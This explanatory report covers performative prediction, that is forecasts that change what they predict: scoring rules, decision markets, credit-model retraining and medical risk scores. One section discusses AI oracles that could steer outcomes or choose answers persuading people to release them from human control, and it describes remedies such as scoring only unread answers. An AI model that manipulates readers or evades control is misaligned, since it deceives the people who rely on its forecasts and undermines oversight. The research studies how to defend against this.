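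With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A forecast of two outcomes is a point on a line, but a forecast of three is a point in a triangle, so the forecaster can move along a contour where honest forecasts all have the same expected score. If the public responds to such a move by making the event more predictable, the misreport raises the forecaster's expected score. The unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence. However, the proof's lower bound is only about 0.013 times the sensitivity when influence is small, so a rule could still be accurate enough in practice.

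### Training that leads to self-consistent forecasts

A forecaster causes the run only if it takes account of how its forecast changes the outcome when choosing that forecast. Several common training methods ignore this effect. In repeated risk minimisation, developers publish a forecast, observe how often the event follows, and choose the forecast that would have scored best on those outcomes. That is the observed frequency, so each forecast p is followed by f(p). If the newspaper starts at 50%, the chance of a run is 47.6%, which becomes the next forecast, and the sequence falls slowly to 10%. If it starts at 70%, the sequence rises to 90%, because nothing in the procedure favours the lower number.

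Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, behaves similarly if the developers score each forecast on the outcome that followed and treat that outcome as fixed when they adjust the model. But reinforcement learning that tries out forecasts and strengthens the highest-scoring ones would find the certain run. Searching over training settings and keeping the model with the highest total score could bring back the same incentive, even if each model's own training treats outcomes as fixed.

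No-regret learning compares the forecaster's total score with that of a rival who knows every published forecast and how the public responds to it. The forecaster has no regret if its average shortfall against the rival shrinks to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues score the rival on the outcomes that the forecaster's own forecasts produced, so the rival gains nothing by steering outcomes. They proved that, under some technical conditions, a forecaster has no regret if and only if its average error also shrinks to zero. Scoring the rival on the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused would instead reward forecasts that make the run certain.

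A prediction market weakens the incentive by spreading it over many traders. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, the published forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital, and each trader receives a quadratic or other proper score. A trader with 1% of the capital has about 1% of the influence. In the bank example, with quadratic scores, such a trader's forecast would be within about 0.6 percentage points of the actual chance of a run. If every trader is small, the market forecast is nearly self-consistent. One very large trader can make it wrong even when the small traders' own forecasts are right. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that all traders know how the public responds, and they don't show that the market reaches an equilibrium.

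*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways steering could arise even if developers never train a model on the effects of its forecasts. A model might learn to search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Competition between companies could select for models that steer. A model trained only on historical data could also start steering after deployment, when it has information that people will read its forecasts.

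### Fines for misreporting

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers adding audits. If a financial institution misreports an economic figure, for instance, a court can demand its documents. In the model, a forecaster is fined if an audit exposes a false forecast, and the chance of exposure increases with the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability.

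Fines reduce the misreporting but don't eliminate it. In the example with the 70% event, the forecaster announced 76.7%. Suppose the chance of exposure equals the squared gap, and the fine is five times the difference between the best and worst possible scores. The forecaster then does best by announcing 70.7%. A larger fine brings the announcement closer to 70% but never all the way, because a very small misreport carries almost no risk of exposure and still earns a little more.

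Chan proposes paying forecasters a fixed salary instead of rewarding accuracy. They would face the same audits, so they would do best by reporting the true probability. This requires an auditor who can recognise the true probability, and Chan notes that a false forecast may look just as plausible. It is also unclear what a fine would mean for an AI system.

The audits also hold forecasters to the baseline probability, which may be wrong once the forecast is public. One version of the model covers elections in which a candidate's supporters stay at home if victory looks certain. A candidate with a 90% chance before publication has a 64% chance after a forecast of 90% is published. An auditor would approve that forecast, even though publishing it makes it 26 points too high.

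### Forecasts for actions that nobody takes

Conditional forecasts, which predict the outcome of each possible action, can be correct even when no single number would be. But decision makers see the result of only the action they take, so a forecaster can lie about the other actions without losing any reward.

Suppose a company can fund one of two projects, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports these numbers, the company funds the first project and the average squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster lowers the first number to 20%, the company funds the second project and the average squared error falls to 0.19. The false forecast is never tested because the company doesn't fund the first project. Othman and Sandholm, who devised these numbers, proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can rule out such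 lies if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

The same problem affects decision markets, in which traders bet on the result of each possible action and the organiser acts on the prices. Bets on actions the organiser does not take are void. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers, A or B, is more likely to finish a project on time. The market puts A's chance at 60% and B's at 80%. A trader who believes A's chance is 70% can profit from correcting the price only if the manager hires A. The trader therefore pushes B's price below 70%, and the manager hires A, the weaker candidate.

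Chen and colleagues solve this by having the manager choose partly at random and dividing each score by the chance of the action taken. If the manager has a 5% chance of hiring A, forecasts about A count 20 times as much when A is hired. On average, a trader therefore earns the same from improving A's price whatever the chance of hiring A, and has no reason to manipulate the decision. They also proved that strict honesty requires every action to have some chance of being chosen.

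Giving every action some chance of being chosen is hard to accept when some of the actions are terrible, because a hospital cannot promise to give a dangerous treatment once in every thousand cases. Making bad actions rarer also increases the payments when they occur, and the organiser's worst possible loss grows without limit as the probability of a bad action approaches zero. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) address the more practical question of how to run a decision market by trading securities.

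Boeken and colleagues proved that the difficulty is more general. An ordinary scoring rule depends only on the forecast for the action taken and the outcome that followed. No useful rule of this kind rewards correct conditional forecasts under every way people might respond to them, even when such forecasts exist. For example, people might choose an action whose outcome is hard to predict whenever the forecasts are close to correct, and one whose outcome is easy to predict otherwise. A forecaster would then earn a higher score by being wrong, even about the action people take.

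They also offer two solutions. In one, the forecaster's reward depends mainly on how well things turn out for the decision maker, with a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose the forecaster receives 1 point if the funded project succeeds and up to 0.2 points for accuracy. Honest forecasts earn 0.65 points on average, while tricking the company into funding the worse project earns about 0.41. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between the projects (0.25 here), or steering the decision could again earn more than honesty. The decision maker must therefore know roughly how large that difference is, and must also be able to value every outcome. Hudson points out that this is often difficult, and that it can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker values.

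The other method removes the penalty for unpredictability. If people take the same action n times and the event follows in a share r of the cases, the forecaster's penalty for a forecast p is

(p − r)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in r, so the average penalty depends only on the forecast's error. In a version of the bank example with many similar banks, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all have an average penalty of zero, and a run that was certain to happen would no longer score best. But the method needs at least two comparable cases for each action, so it can't be used for one-off events. It also leaves the forecaster indifferent between the two projects, since an accurate forecast for either has no penalty on average. Lying about the better project would no longer reduce the forecaster's average penalty, but it wouldn't increase it either.

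### Forecasters who compete with each other

Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and reward each one with the difference between their own accuracy score and the average score of the others. Choosing an action that is easier to predict then raises every forecaster's accuracy score equally, so none of them gains from it.

In the project example, suppose one forecaster understates the better project's chance as 20% while the other honestly says 50%. The company believes the more favourable forecast for each project, so it funds the better one. The liar's average squared error is 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the liar loses 0.09 points to the rival. Exaggerating the worse project's chance also backfires, because if the company funds that project, the exaggerated forecast is scored against its results.

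Hudson proved that, in every equilibrium of this kind of zero-sum competition, the decision maker takes their preferred action and the forecasts for that action are honest. No other scoring rule that treats outcomes alike achieves this. Forecasts for other actions can still be somewhat wrong. To correct those, the decision maker can randomise among actions they would be willing to take, so they don't have to commit to trying a terrible one.

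The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, the choice of dish is still open, and a forecast of a disappointing lunch could lead them to order something cheap. More detail means more actions to compare, but repeatedly halving the list finds the best of 1,000 actions in about ten comparisons.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that predicted which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions, and designed the training to reward the networks for influencing the choice. Networks trained without competition became more accurate about the action chosen but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and results kept improving. Competition between two different predictions from the same network also removed steering the network had already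 learned, and did so faster than training in which the forecasts had no influence. The problems were artificial, and the proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information, which may not be true in real decisions.

### Oracles whose scored answers nobody reads

Much of this research responds to a proposal in AI safety to build powerful AI systems as oracles, which only answer questions. An oracle can still affect the world through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worried that a very capable one might choose answers that persuade people to release it from human control. As an extreme case of steering towards predictable outcomes, Hudson mentions that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

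Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed rewarding the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. For each question, there is a small chance that the system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Influencing readers can't raise its score, so with a proper scoring rule it does best to predict what will happen if nobody sees its answer, which this report calls a baseline.

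In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read its forecasts, but not when people did. For that company, the self-consistent forecast, meaning one that comes true when people read it, would have been 10.5, which is very different from the 6 it would have earned if nobody had read a forecast.

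The design limits what people can ask. An automatic system must be able to score the answer, and the event must still play out when nobody reads the answer. For instance, the oracle can't usefully predict whether a treatment will work unless doctors still try the treatment when the prediction goes unread. People also can't ask a second oracle the same question while the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle will then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. This restriction could be difficult to enforce, since *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) argues that building one oracle would be evidence that others could exist. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the answer goes unread only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so nobody has to hide real answers.

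Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers. This limits the harm an answer can do, but people still read the answer, so it can affect the outcome it predicts. For example, a prediction that a stock will rise can come true because investors read it and buy the stock.

Oesterheld and colleagues want forecasts to be self-consistent so that readers can rely on them. This is less strict than requiring the forecaster to have no interest in its influence. They acknowledge that self-consistency isn't enough for safety, because a self-consistent forecast can have bad consequences. The newspaper's AI could settle on a 90% chance of a run at each bank, cause runs at nine banks in ten, and be perfectly calibrated. They suggest using such a system only where there is a single self-consistent forecast and its consequences are acceptable. To check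 this, the newspaper would need to know how readers would react to forecasts it has never published, but Oesterheld and colleagues assume in their model that only the forecaster knows that.

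## Credit scoring and repeated retraining

Lenders periodically retrain their default models on recent loans, and the previous model's forecasts helped set the interest rates on those loans. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a high predicted risk raises a borrower's interest rate, which makes default more likely. If this happens, the next model is trained on more defaults among these borrowers and predicts an even higher risk for them. Applicants also learn what lowers their predicted risk and adjust their finances accordingly.

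Suppose 10% of a group of similar borrowers default if the bank treats them as riskless and charges its lowest interest rate. For each percentage point of predicted risk, the bank raises the rate enough to add half a percentage point to the default rate. The first model, fitted to loans at the lowest rate, predicts 10%. The bank raises the rate accordingly, and 15% default. The next model predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. Later forecasts rise to 17.5% and then 18.75%, with each retraining halving the remaining gap to 20%. A forecast of 20% would match the default rate it produces, which is 10% plus half of 20%.

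In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) gives the general rule for how retraining changes forecasts. If the default rate after a forecast of p is s + bp, retraining replaces p with s + bp. Each retraining multiplies the gap between the forecast and s/(1 − b) by b, so the forecasts converge to s/(1 − b) whenever b is between −1 and 1. Hardt calls s the stable signal because the model does not influence that part of the outcome.

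If b is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the forecasts rise from 10% to 22%, 36%, 54%, 74% and 99%, and stop rising only when they reach 100%. b could be negative if the bank gave extra help to borrowers with high predicted risk. Retraining would then produce forecasts that are alternately too high and too low. With s at 30% and b at −0.5, the forecasts are 30%, 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, again approaching 20%. If b is below −1, the swings grow with each retraining.

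### Stable and optimal models

A bank that has reached 20% has no reason to retrain, since it would get the same forecast back. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. In terms of the distribution map D, the parameters θ_S are stable if

θ_S minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over all θ, with Z drawn from D(θ_S).

Alternatives to θ_S are all evaluated on the data that deploying θ_S produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk PR(θ), which is a model's expected loss on the data that deploying that same model would produce.

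The two can be far apart. In the bank example, the average squared error of a forecast p works out at 0.1 + 0.3p. The stable forecast of 20% is perfectly calibrated and has an error of 0.16. The optimal forecast is 0%, with an error of 0.10. It is ten points too low, but only half as many borrowers default. (Squared error takes no account of profit, and a bank that charged everyone its lowest rate might lose money.)

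An optimal model's forecasts can also be too extreme. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% after a forecast of 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by a quarter of a point. The stable forecast is 63.3%. The optimal forecast is 70%, even though heads then comes up only 65% of the time. Its expected squared error is lower because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, but the improvement is small, from 0.232 to 0.230.

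### Why weak reactions let retraining settle

Real models have many parameters, so the slope b needs a more general counterpart. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models θ and θ′.

W is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. When ε is small, similar models produce similar data.

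Their main theorem concerns repeated risk minimisation, which in this notation means that

θ_{t+1} minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over all θ, with Z drawn from D(θ_t).

Two properties of the loss matter. Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum curvature: the slope of the loss rises by at least γ for each unit of distance from its lowest point. Smoothness, β, limits how much that slope can change when the data or the parameters move by one unit. If

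ε < γ/β,

there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

If two models are a distance d apart, the data they bring about differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the expected loss by at most βεd. Since that slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance, the lowest point of the loss can move by at most (εβ/γ)d. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, and each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the bank example, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. It is 0.5, the slope in that example.

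Convergence can fail if any of the conditions fails. Suppose the loss is βyθ, which has no curvature in θ, θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. A model with positive θ produces positive outcomes, so retraining sets θ to −1. That produces negative outcomes, so the next retraining sets θ to 1. Retraining alternates between the two forever, however small ε is. Sharp cutoffs can also prevent convergence. The maintenance crew's 30% rule makes a retrained forecast alternate between 40% and 10%.

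Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are never more than 2Kε/γ apart, where K is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. This guarantees a small gap only if the reaction is weak or the curvature is strong. In the bank example K is 1, so the bound is 50 percentage points, and the actual gap is 20.

### Applicants who change their features

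Interest rates affect whether people default, but applicants can also change what the bank sees without changing their risk. Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 5% plus 0.2 points for every percentage point of the credit card limit that an applicant uses. Applicants learn this, pay down their cards by ten percentage points of the limit just before applying, and borrow again afterwards. Their predicted risks fall by two points, but their real risks stay the same. The retrained model adds the two points back for everybody, so the applicants are back where they started despite the effort. If only half of them had paid down their cards, the retrained model would add about one point for everybody and overestimate the risk of those who hadn't.

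Researchers call this problem strategic classification. The bank moves first by deploying a model, and each applicant then makes whatever changes are worth the effort or expense. The bank does best by choosing a model that accounts for those changes in advance. Game theorists call this choice a Stackelberg equilibrium, and it is the same as the performative optimum. Lenders can also prompt changes by telling rejected applicants what to alter. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this practice, called algorithmic recourse, fits the same framework.

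Perdomo and colleagues simulated the game with data on 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring competition, about 45% of whom had defaulted. The model used ten features. Applicants could change three of them: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real estate loans they had. Each applicant shifted these features by ε times the model's weights, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk. A higher ε meant that the features were easier to change. The shifts did not affect anyone's chance of default.

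Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. The theorem's limit on ε, γ/β, was very conservative. With the penalty the researchers added to give the loss enough curvature, the limit was at most about 0.027, and only one of the values they tried, 0.01, was below it. They also tested a version that takes a single gradient step per round, which converged for small ε even though every value they tried was above the theoretical limit for that method. A lender who exceeds the limit loses the guarantee that retraining will settle, but it may still settle.

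The simulation treated the 18,357 people as the whole population, so the model had no sampling error. For a lender with limited data, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee requires a sensitivity below half the usual limit and a number of loans that grows exponentially with the number of features.

### A stable model can be the worst one

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes a case in which retraining converges steadily to the worst model available. To illustrate, suppose a lender chooses how much to lend in a town, θ, between 0 and 1. Lending costs θ²/2 and earns θz, where z is the return per unit lent. Lending also builds up the town's economy, so z = 0.75θ.

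A lender who retrains each year assumes that last year's return, z, is a fixed property of the town, and so lends θ = z, the best choice for that return. Starting from θ = 1, the lender sees a return of 0.75 and lends 0.75, then sees 0.5625 and lends that. Profit, which is 0.25θ² once the town has reacted, falls from 0.25 to 0.14 to 0.08 and continues towards zero. The only stable choice is to lend nothing. The lender then observes a return of zero, as predicted, although lending the full amount would have earned 0.25 every year.

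Here γ and β are both 1, so the sensitivity of 0.75 is below the convergence limit of 1. Miller and colleagues show that retraining can converge on a bad choice once the sensitivity exceeds half that limit. In this town, lending nothing is the best choice when the sensitivity is below 0.5, but it becomes the worst choice between 0.5 and 1, where retraining still leads to it.

To do better, the lender has to learn how the town reacts. Miller and colleagues propose deploying a range of models, estimating the distribution map from the results, and then choosing the model that does best under that estimate. They prove that this works efficiently when the model shifts the data by an amount proportional to its parameters, as in Perdomo and colleagues' simulation. The lender must be willing to try models it expects to do worse. For example, a few years of small loans would look like a mistake to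 anyone who judged them on last year's returns.

### Strong reactions and a changing economy

Several results from 2026 deal with reactions too strong for the original theorem. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, δp², to the squared error. Retraining then replaces p with (s + bp)/(1 + δ), and the forecasts settle if b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. When b is 1.2, the bank's forecasts rose to 100% without the penalty, but with δ = 1 they settle at 12.5%.

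However, the forecasts settle at the wrong number. After a forecast of 12.5%, the default rate is 10% + 1.2 × 12.5% = 25%. A second group with a stable signal of 20% would get a forecast of 25% and default at a rate of 50%. The riskier group still ranks higher, but both forecasts are half the actual default rate. Hardt accepts this and concludes that only the ranking survives strong feedback. That may be enough for a video site choosing what to show first, but a bank that sets interest rates needs the probabilities. The bank can't simply double the published forecasts, because borrowers would react to the doubled ones.

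Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove all assumptions about how people react. They use no-regret algorithms, which update a model each round so that its average loss is no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. As with the online calibration algorithms that Perdomo used, this guarantee holds however the data are generated, even when borrowers react to the model. So if the lender keeps every model from T rounds and picks one at random for each new applicant, the mixture is stable, meaning that no single model would do better on the data the mixture produces, except by a margin that shrinks to zero as T grows.

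Ordinary retraining qualifies if each model is fitted to all past data, not just the latest. In the machine example, suppose the factory starts with one month of records showing a 40% failure rate, and each forecast is the average rate over all months so far. Its forecasts are 40%, 25%, 30%, 32.5% and 28%, approaching 30%. For squared error on probabilities, Farina and Perdomo's formula limits the average margin after T rounds to (ln T + 1)/T, which is about 0.06 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000, with just one new case per round.

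The randomisation is hard to avoid. A single stable model may not exist, and finding one that does can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which computer scientists believe to be intractable. But randomising means two applicants with identical files could get different scores by chance, and a lender might struggle to justify the difference to the one who paid more. Farina and Perdomo also stress that a stable mixture, like a stable model, can have the highest performative risk of all.

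The result extends to several lenders whose models affect the same borrowers. Earlier theory required borrowers' combined reactions to be small, which is harder to satisfy with more lenders. For example, four lenders reach the joint limit if each is at half the single-lender limit. With no-regret algorithms, the number of lenders doesn't matter. The result also holds if borrowers react to a lender's whole history of models, as they would if they were still paying off old loans.

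Default rates also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data in round t as a mixture,

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_tP_t,

where P_t is a distribution that the model does not influence and α_t is its share. This outside share weakens the feedback. If half of a bank's data come from loans on fixed terms, where 10% default, a reaction of 1.2 falls to 0.6 and the forecasts settle at 25%. The average default rate is then 25% as well. But it combines 40% among the borrowers whose interest rates depend on the forecast with 10% among the others, so the forecast is wrong for both groups.

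If P_t keeps changing, the stable model moves and retraining follows one step behind. Lee and Zrnic proved that retraining's total extra loss, compared with deploying the current stable model in every round, grows at most in proportion to the distance the stable model travels. They tested this in a simulation based on credit card records of 30,000 people. When the outside group changed at random in every round, retraining did better if the group's share shrank quickly, but when the group stayed the same, retraining did better if its share stayed large.

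### Approval cutoffs with a promised error rate

A bank may care less about each predicted probability than about keeping one kind of error below a limit. Suppose it automatically approves every applicant whose predicted risk is below a cutoff and sends the rest to a human reviewer. It wants to limit the share of all applicants who are approved automatically and then fall seriously behind on payments. Raising the cutoff saves reviewers' time, but it also approves more applicants who will fall behind and gives more applicants a reason to adjust their files.

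Li and colleagues designed a procedure for this, called Performative Risk Control. It treats the model as a black box and changes only the cutoff:

1. Start with a cutoff of zero, so that the system approves nobody.
2. Collect a sample of cases under the current cutoff, with their outcomes.
3. For each higher cutoff, add up the error rate it would have had on that sample, a margin for sampling error, and a guard term equal to τ times the increase in the cutoff.
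4. Move to the highest cutoff at which the sum stays within the limit. Stop if the increase is smaller than a preset minimum, and otherwise go back to step 2.

The guard term allows for reactions to the new cutoff that the old sample can't show. Suppose the limit is 30%, the current cutoff is 20% and τ is 1.4. A cutoff of 30% would have had an error rate of 15% on the sample. Adding 4 points for sampling error and 14 for the guard (1.4 × 10) gives 33%, which is over the limit. For a cutoff of 25%, the sum might be 12 + 4 + 7 = 23%, so the bank can raise the cutoff to at least 25% now and reassess it once applicants have reacted.

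Sensitivity here means how far the distribution of errors shifts per unit of change in the cutoff. If τ is at least as large as the sensitivity, then with a probability the bank chooses, such as 90%, every cutoff along the way keeps the error within the limit after applicants react. If the cutoff moves from zero at all, the error at the final cutoff is also within a chosen tolerance of the limit, so the cutoff isn't needlessly strict. If the samples are too small for the chosen tolerance, the cutoff stays at zero and the bank approves nobody.

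Li and colleagues tested the procedure on the same competition data, with 2,000 cases per round, an error limit of 30% and a tolerance of 8.2 points. Simulated applicants could lower their predicted risk by up to 0.3, and did so if that got them under the cutoff. The measured sensitivity was at most 1.38. The procedure's guarantee held for guards above that level, and the final error also stayed within the limit for some lower guards, including 0.5. Larger guards led to smaller steps and more rounds. The limit was loose. About half the people in the sample had fallen seriously behind on payments, so an error rate of 30% of all applicants means automatically approving roughly three in five of those who had.

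A second test was closer to real lending, with a delinquency rate of 6.4%, and the goal was to limit the average of the worst 10% of losses. The test needed 10,000 cases per round because most borrowers repay, and their outcomes reveal little about large losses. It also needed a guard ten times the measured sensitivity of 0.205. In both tests the researchers had an outcome for every applicant, whereas a real bank would have none for the people its reviewers turned down.

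### Prediction sets that stay reliable

Conformal prediction gives each applicant a set of possible outcomes, such as "repays", "defaults" or both, that contains the true outcome at least, say, 90% of the time. The usual method scores each possible outcome by how badly it fits the model's prediction. It then finds the score that about 90% of the true outcomes in a fresh sample stay below, and includes every outcome that scores no higher. This requires no assumptions about the model, but future applicants must come from the same distribution as the sample.

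Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study when a 90% coverage guarantee can hold at the stable model. They measure sensitivity by L, the largest change in the probability of any event per unit of change in the model. Suppose a bank deploys a model within a distance d of the stable one and then draws its calibration sample. Its prediction sets will contain the true outcome at the stable model at least 90% − Ld of the time. If L is 0.5 and d is 0.04, that is at least 88%. The bank can therefore retrain first and calibrate afterwards.

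Getting close to the stable model takes more data as L grows. In the bank example with a slope of 0.5, the stable forecast is twice the stable signal, so a one-point error in estimating the signal becomes a two-point error in the stable forecast. With a slope of 0.9, it becomes a ten-point error. In general, the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − L). Halving a sampling error takes four times the data, so the amount of data needed grows like 1/(1 − L)². Compared with L = 0, that is four times as much at L = 0.5, about eleven times at 0.7 and a hundred times at 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that no method whose sets are informative can improve on this rate in the worst case. Without curvature and smoothness in the loss, their own method may need data that grows like 1/(1 − L)³, or a thousand times as much at 0.9.

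Once L reaches 1, no amount of data is enough to guarantee useful sets in every possible environment. The proof compares two environments. In the first, the default rate is always slightly above the forecast, say by 0.01 points, until it nears 100%. In the second, it is always slightly below, until it nears zero. Retraining carries the forecast up to almost 100% in the first, where the right set at the stable model is "defaults", and down to almost zero in the second, where the right set is "repays". A bank can't reliably detect a difference of 0.02 points in the default rate from a thousand loans, so it can be safe in both environments only by answering "both", which is uninformative. If the bank collects more loans, the same argument applies with a smaller difference.

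This describes the worst case, and a particular bank with L above 1 may have no such problem. It doesn't contradict Perdomo's finding that calibrated forecasts are possible however people react. A forecast of 50% can be perfectly calibrated for a group of borrowers if half of them default, but it does not rule out either outcome for any one of them.

In simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, the sample needed to bring the shortfall in coverage below two percentage points was about 107/(1 − L)² + 97. That is 204 cases with no feedback and 525 at L = 0.5, or about 2.6 times as many, compared with four times as many under the fourfold rule. Mahrous and Di Pietro also used the credit competition data. As simulated applicants manipulated their features more, the coverage of prediction sets based on old data fell well below 90%. Retraining and then drawing a fresh sample kept coverage close to 90%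 but made the sets noticeably wider.

### Can a lender know its sensitivity?

All of these guarantees depend on a number that describes how people would react to models the bank has never used. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this number is typically unknown and suggest using knowledge of the field to set a cautious bound on it. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating it from pilot deployments.

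Their lending example shows what estimating L would involve. A bank scores applicants' credit from 0 to 1 and lends to everyone above a cutoff. Receiving a loan changes a person's chance of default by λ. Moving the cutoff affects only the people whose scores lie between the old and new cutoffs. If a shift of 0.01 never affects more than 3% of applicants and λ is 20 percentage points, then L is at most 0.2 × 0.03 / 0.01 = 0.6. The bank can count the applicants near each cutoff, but to find λ it has to know how the same people would have fared without the loan, which its records do not contain.

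L also depends on the units of the cutoff. If the bank expressed the cutoff in points out of 100, the same calculation would give an L of 0.006. A value below 1 is therefore meaningful only if the distance between models has a natural unit, as it does when both the model and the outcome are probabilities. Perdomo and colleagues' ratio εβ/γ avoids this problem because a change in the units of the parameters cancels out.

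Hardt shows that a bank could in principle use its retraining history to estimate how its forecasts affect defaults. If its successive forecasts are 10%, 15% and 17.5%, they rise by 5 points and then by 2.5. So b, the rise in the default rate per point of forecast, is 0.5, and s, the default rate at a forecast of zero, is 10%. The bank can then go directly to the stable forecast of 20%. But this method fails if anything else changes the default rate. Suppose a recession adds two points to it between the two retrainings. The forecasts are then 10%, 15% and 19.5%, and the bank would calculate a b of 0.9 and a stable forecast of 60%, when the correct forecast is 24%.

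Using two models at once is safer. If the bank randomly splits its borrowers during the recession and treats one half as a 10% risk and the other as a 15% risk, the default rates are 17% and 19.5%. The recession raises both rates, but the 2.5-point difference between them still gives a b of 0.5. Lee and Zrnic use the same kind of split, with two slightly different models, to search for the performative optimum.

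Even a good experiment gives only a lower bound on the sensitivities in these theorems, because the definitions cover every pair of models and the experiment compares one pair. It can show that L is too high, but not that it is low enough. A pilot may also end before applicants have worked out how to respond to the new model. The credit experiments by Perdomo, Li, Lee, Mahrous and their colleagues don't measure how sensitive real borrowers are. They all start from real financial records, but the researchers chose the rule for how applicants react, so the results only show how the methods perform at a given sensitivity.

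A lender that can't measure the reaction can still weaken it by giving the forecast less influence on the decision, which Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend when L is too high. If the bank in the first example passed on half as much of the predicted risk in its interest rates, and borrowers reacted in proportion, b would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Retraining would then settle at a default rate of 13.3% instead of 20%, but the bank would also collect less interest from its riskier borrowers to cover their defaults.

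## Medical risk scores

A hospital calculates patients' risks in order to treat some of them differently, so it rarely wants to reduce a score's influence on treatment the way a bank can reduce its forecasts' influence on interest rates. Past treatment affected the records the model learned from, and treatment guided by the score then changes the outcomes the hospital later uses to evaluate the score.

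### Treatment in the training data

In a 1997 comparison of machine-learning methods, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because hospitals had given them intensive care. The aim was to treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others. Caruana and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2015.

Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 20% die if they stay at home, while 10% of other pneumonia patients die in hospital. If a hospital gives its asthmatic patients intensive care, a model trained on its records correctly gives them half the risk of the others. If the hospital then sends its low-risk patients home, the death rate among asthmatic patients rises from 5% to 20%.

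van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call the 5% a risk "under current care". It holds only while doctors go on treating patients as they did in the records. Developers often don't define current care precisely, so a doctor who sees a high risk can't tell which treatments the number already allows for.

Including treatment as an input doesn't solve the problem. PREDICT, a model based on more than 400,000 primary care patients in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and includes blood pressure medication among its inputs. Van Geloven and colleagues used it to estimate the risk for a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, and got 15%. When they changed only the medication entry to "no", the estimate fell to 11%. This doesn't show that stopping the medication would lower her risk, because people on the medication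 were probably less healthy to begin with, and the model has no input for an earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure.

Training only on patients who didn't take the medication would again give her about 11%, because those patients were healthier than she is. Training only on treated patients has the opposite problem. A review of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, found 58 studies, all based only on patients who had received it. In 11 of them, the stated main aim was to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO.

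### A harmful model with a rising AUC

If a hospital sent asthmatic patients home, more of them would die than the model predicted. Zezulka and Genin point out that the extra deaths would at least alert the staff. A mistake is harder to notice when a model predicts a bad outcome and doctors respond by withholding treatment.

van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

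Here is a version with invented numbers, for 500 patients of each kind:

| Tumour | Forecast survival | Survival when everyone is treated | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Under the new policy, 100 more patients die within six months, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70. With only two possible forecasts, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher forecast and the share of those who died who had the lower one. These shares were 350 of 600 and 250 of 400 before the change, and both are 350 of 500 after it.

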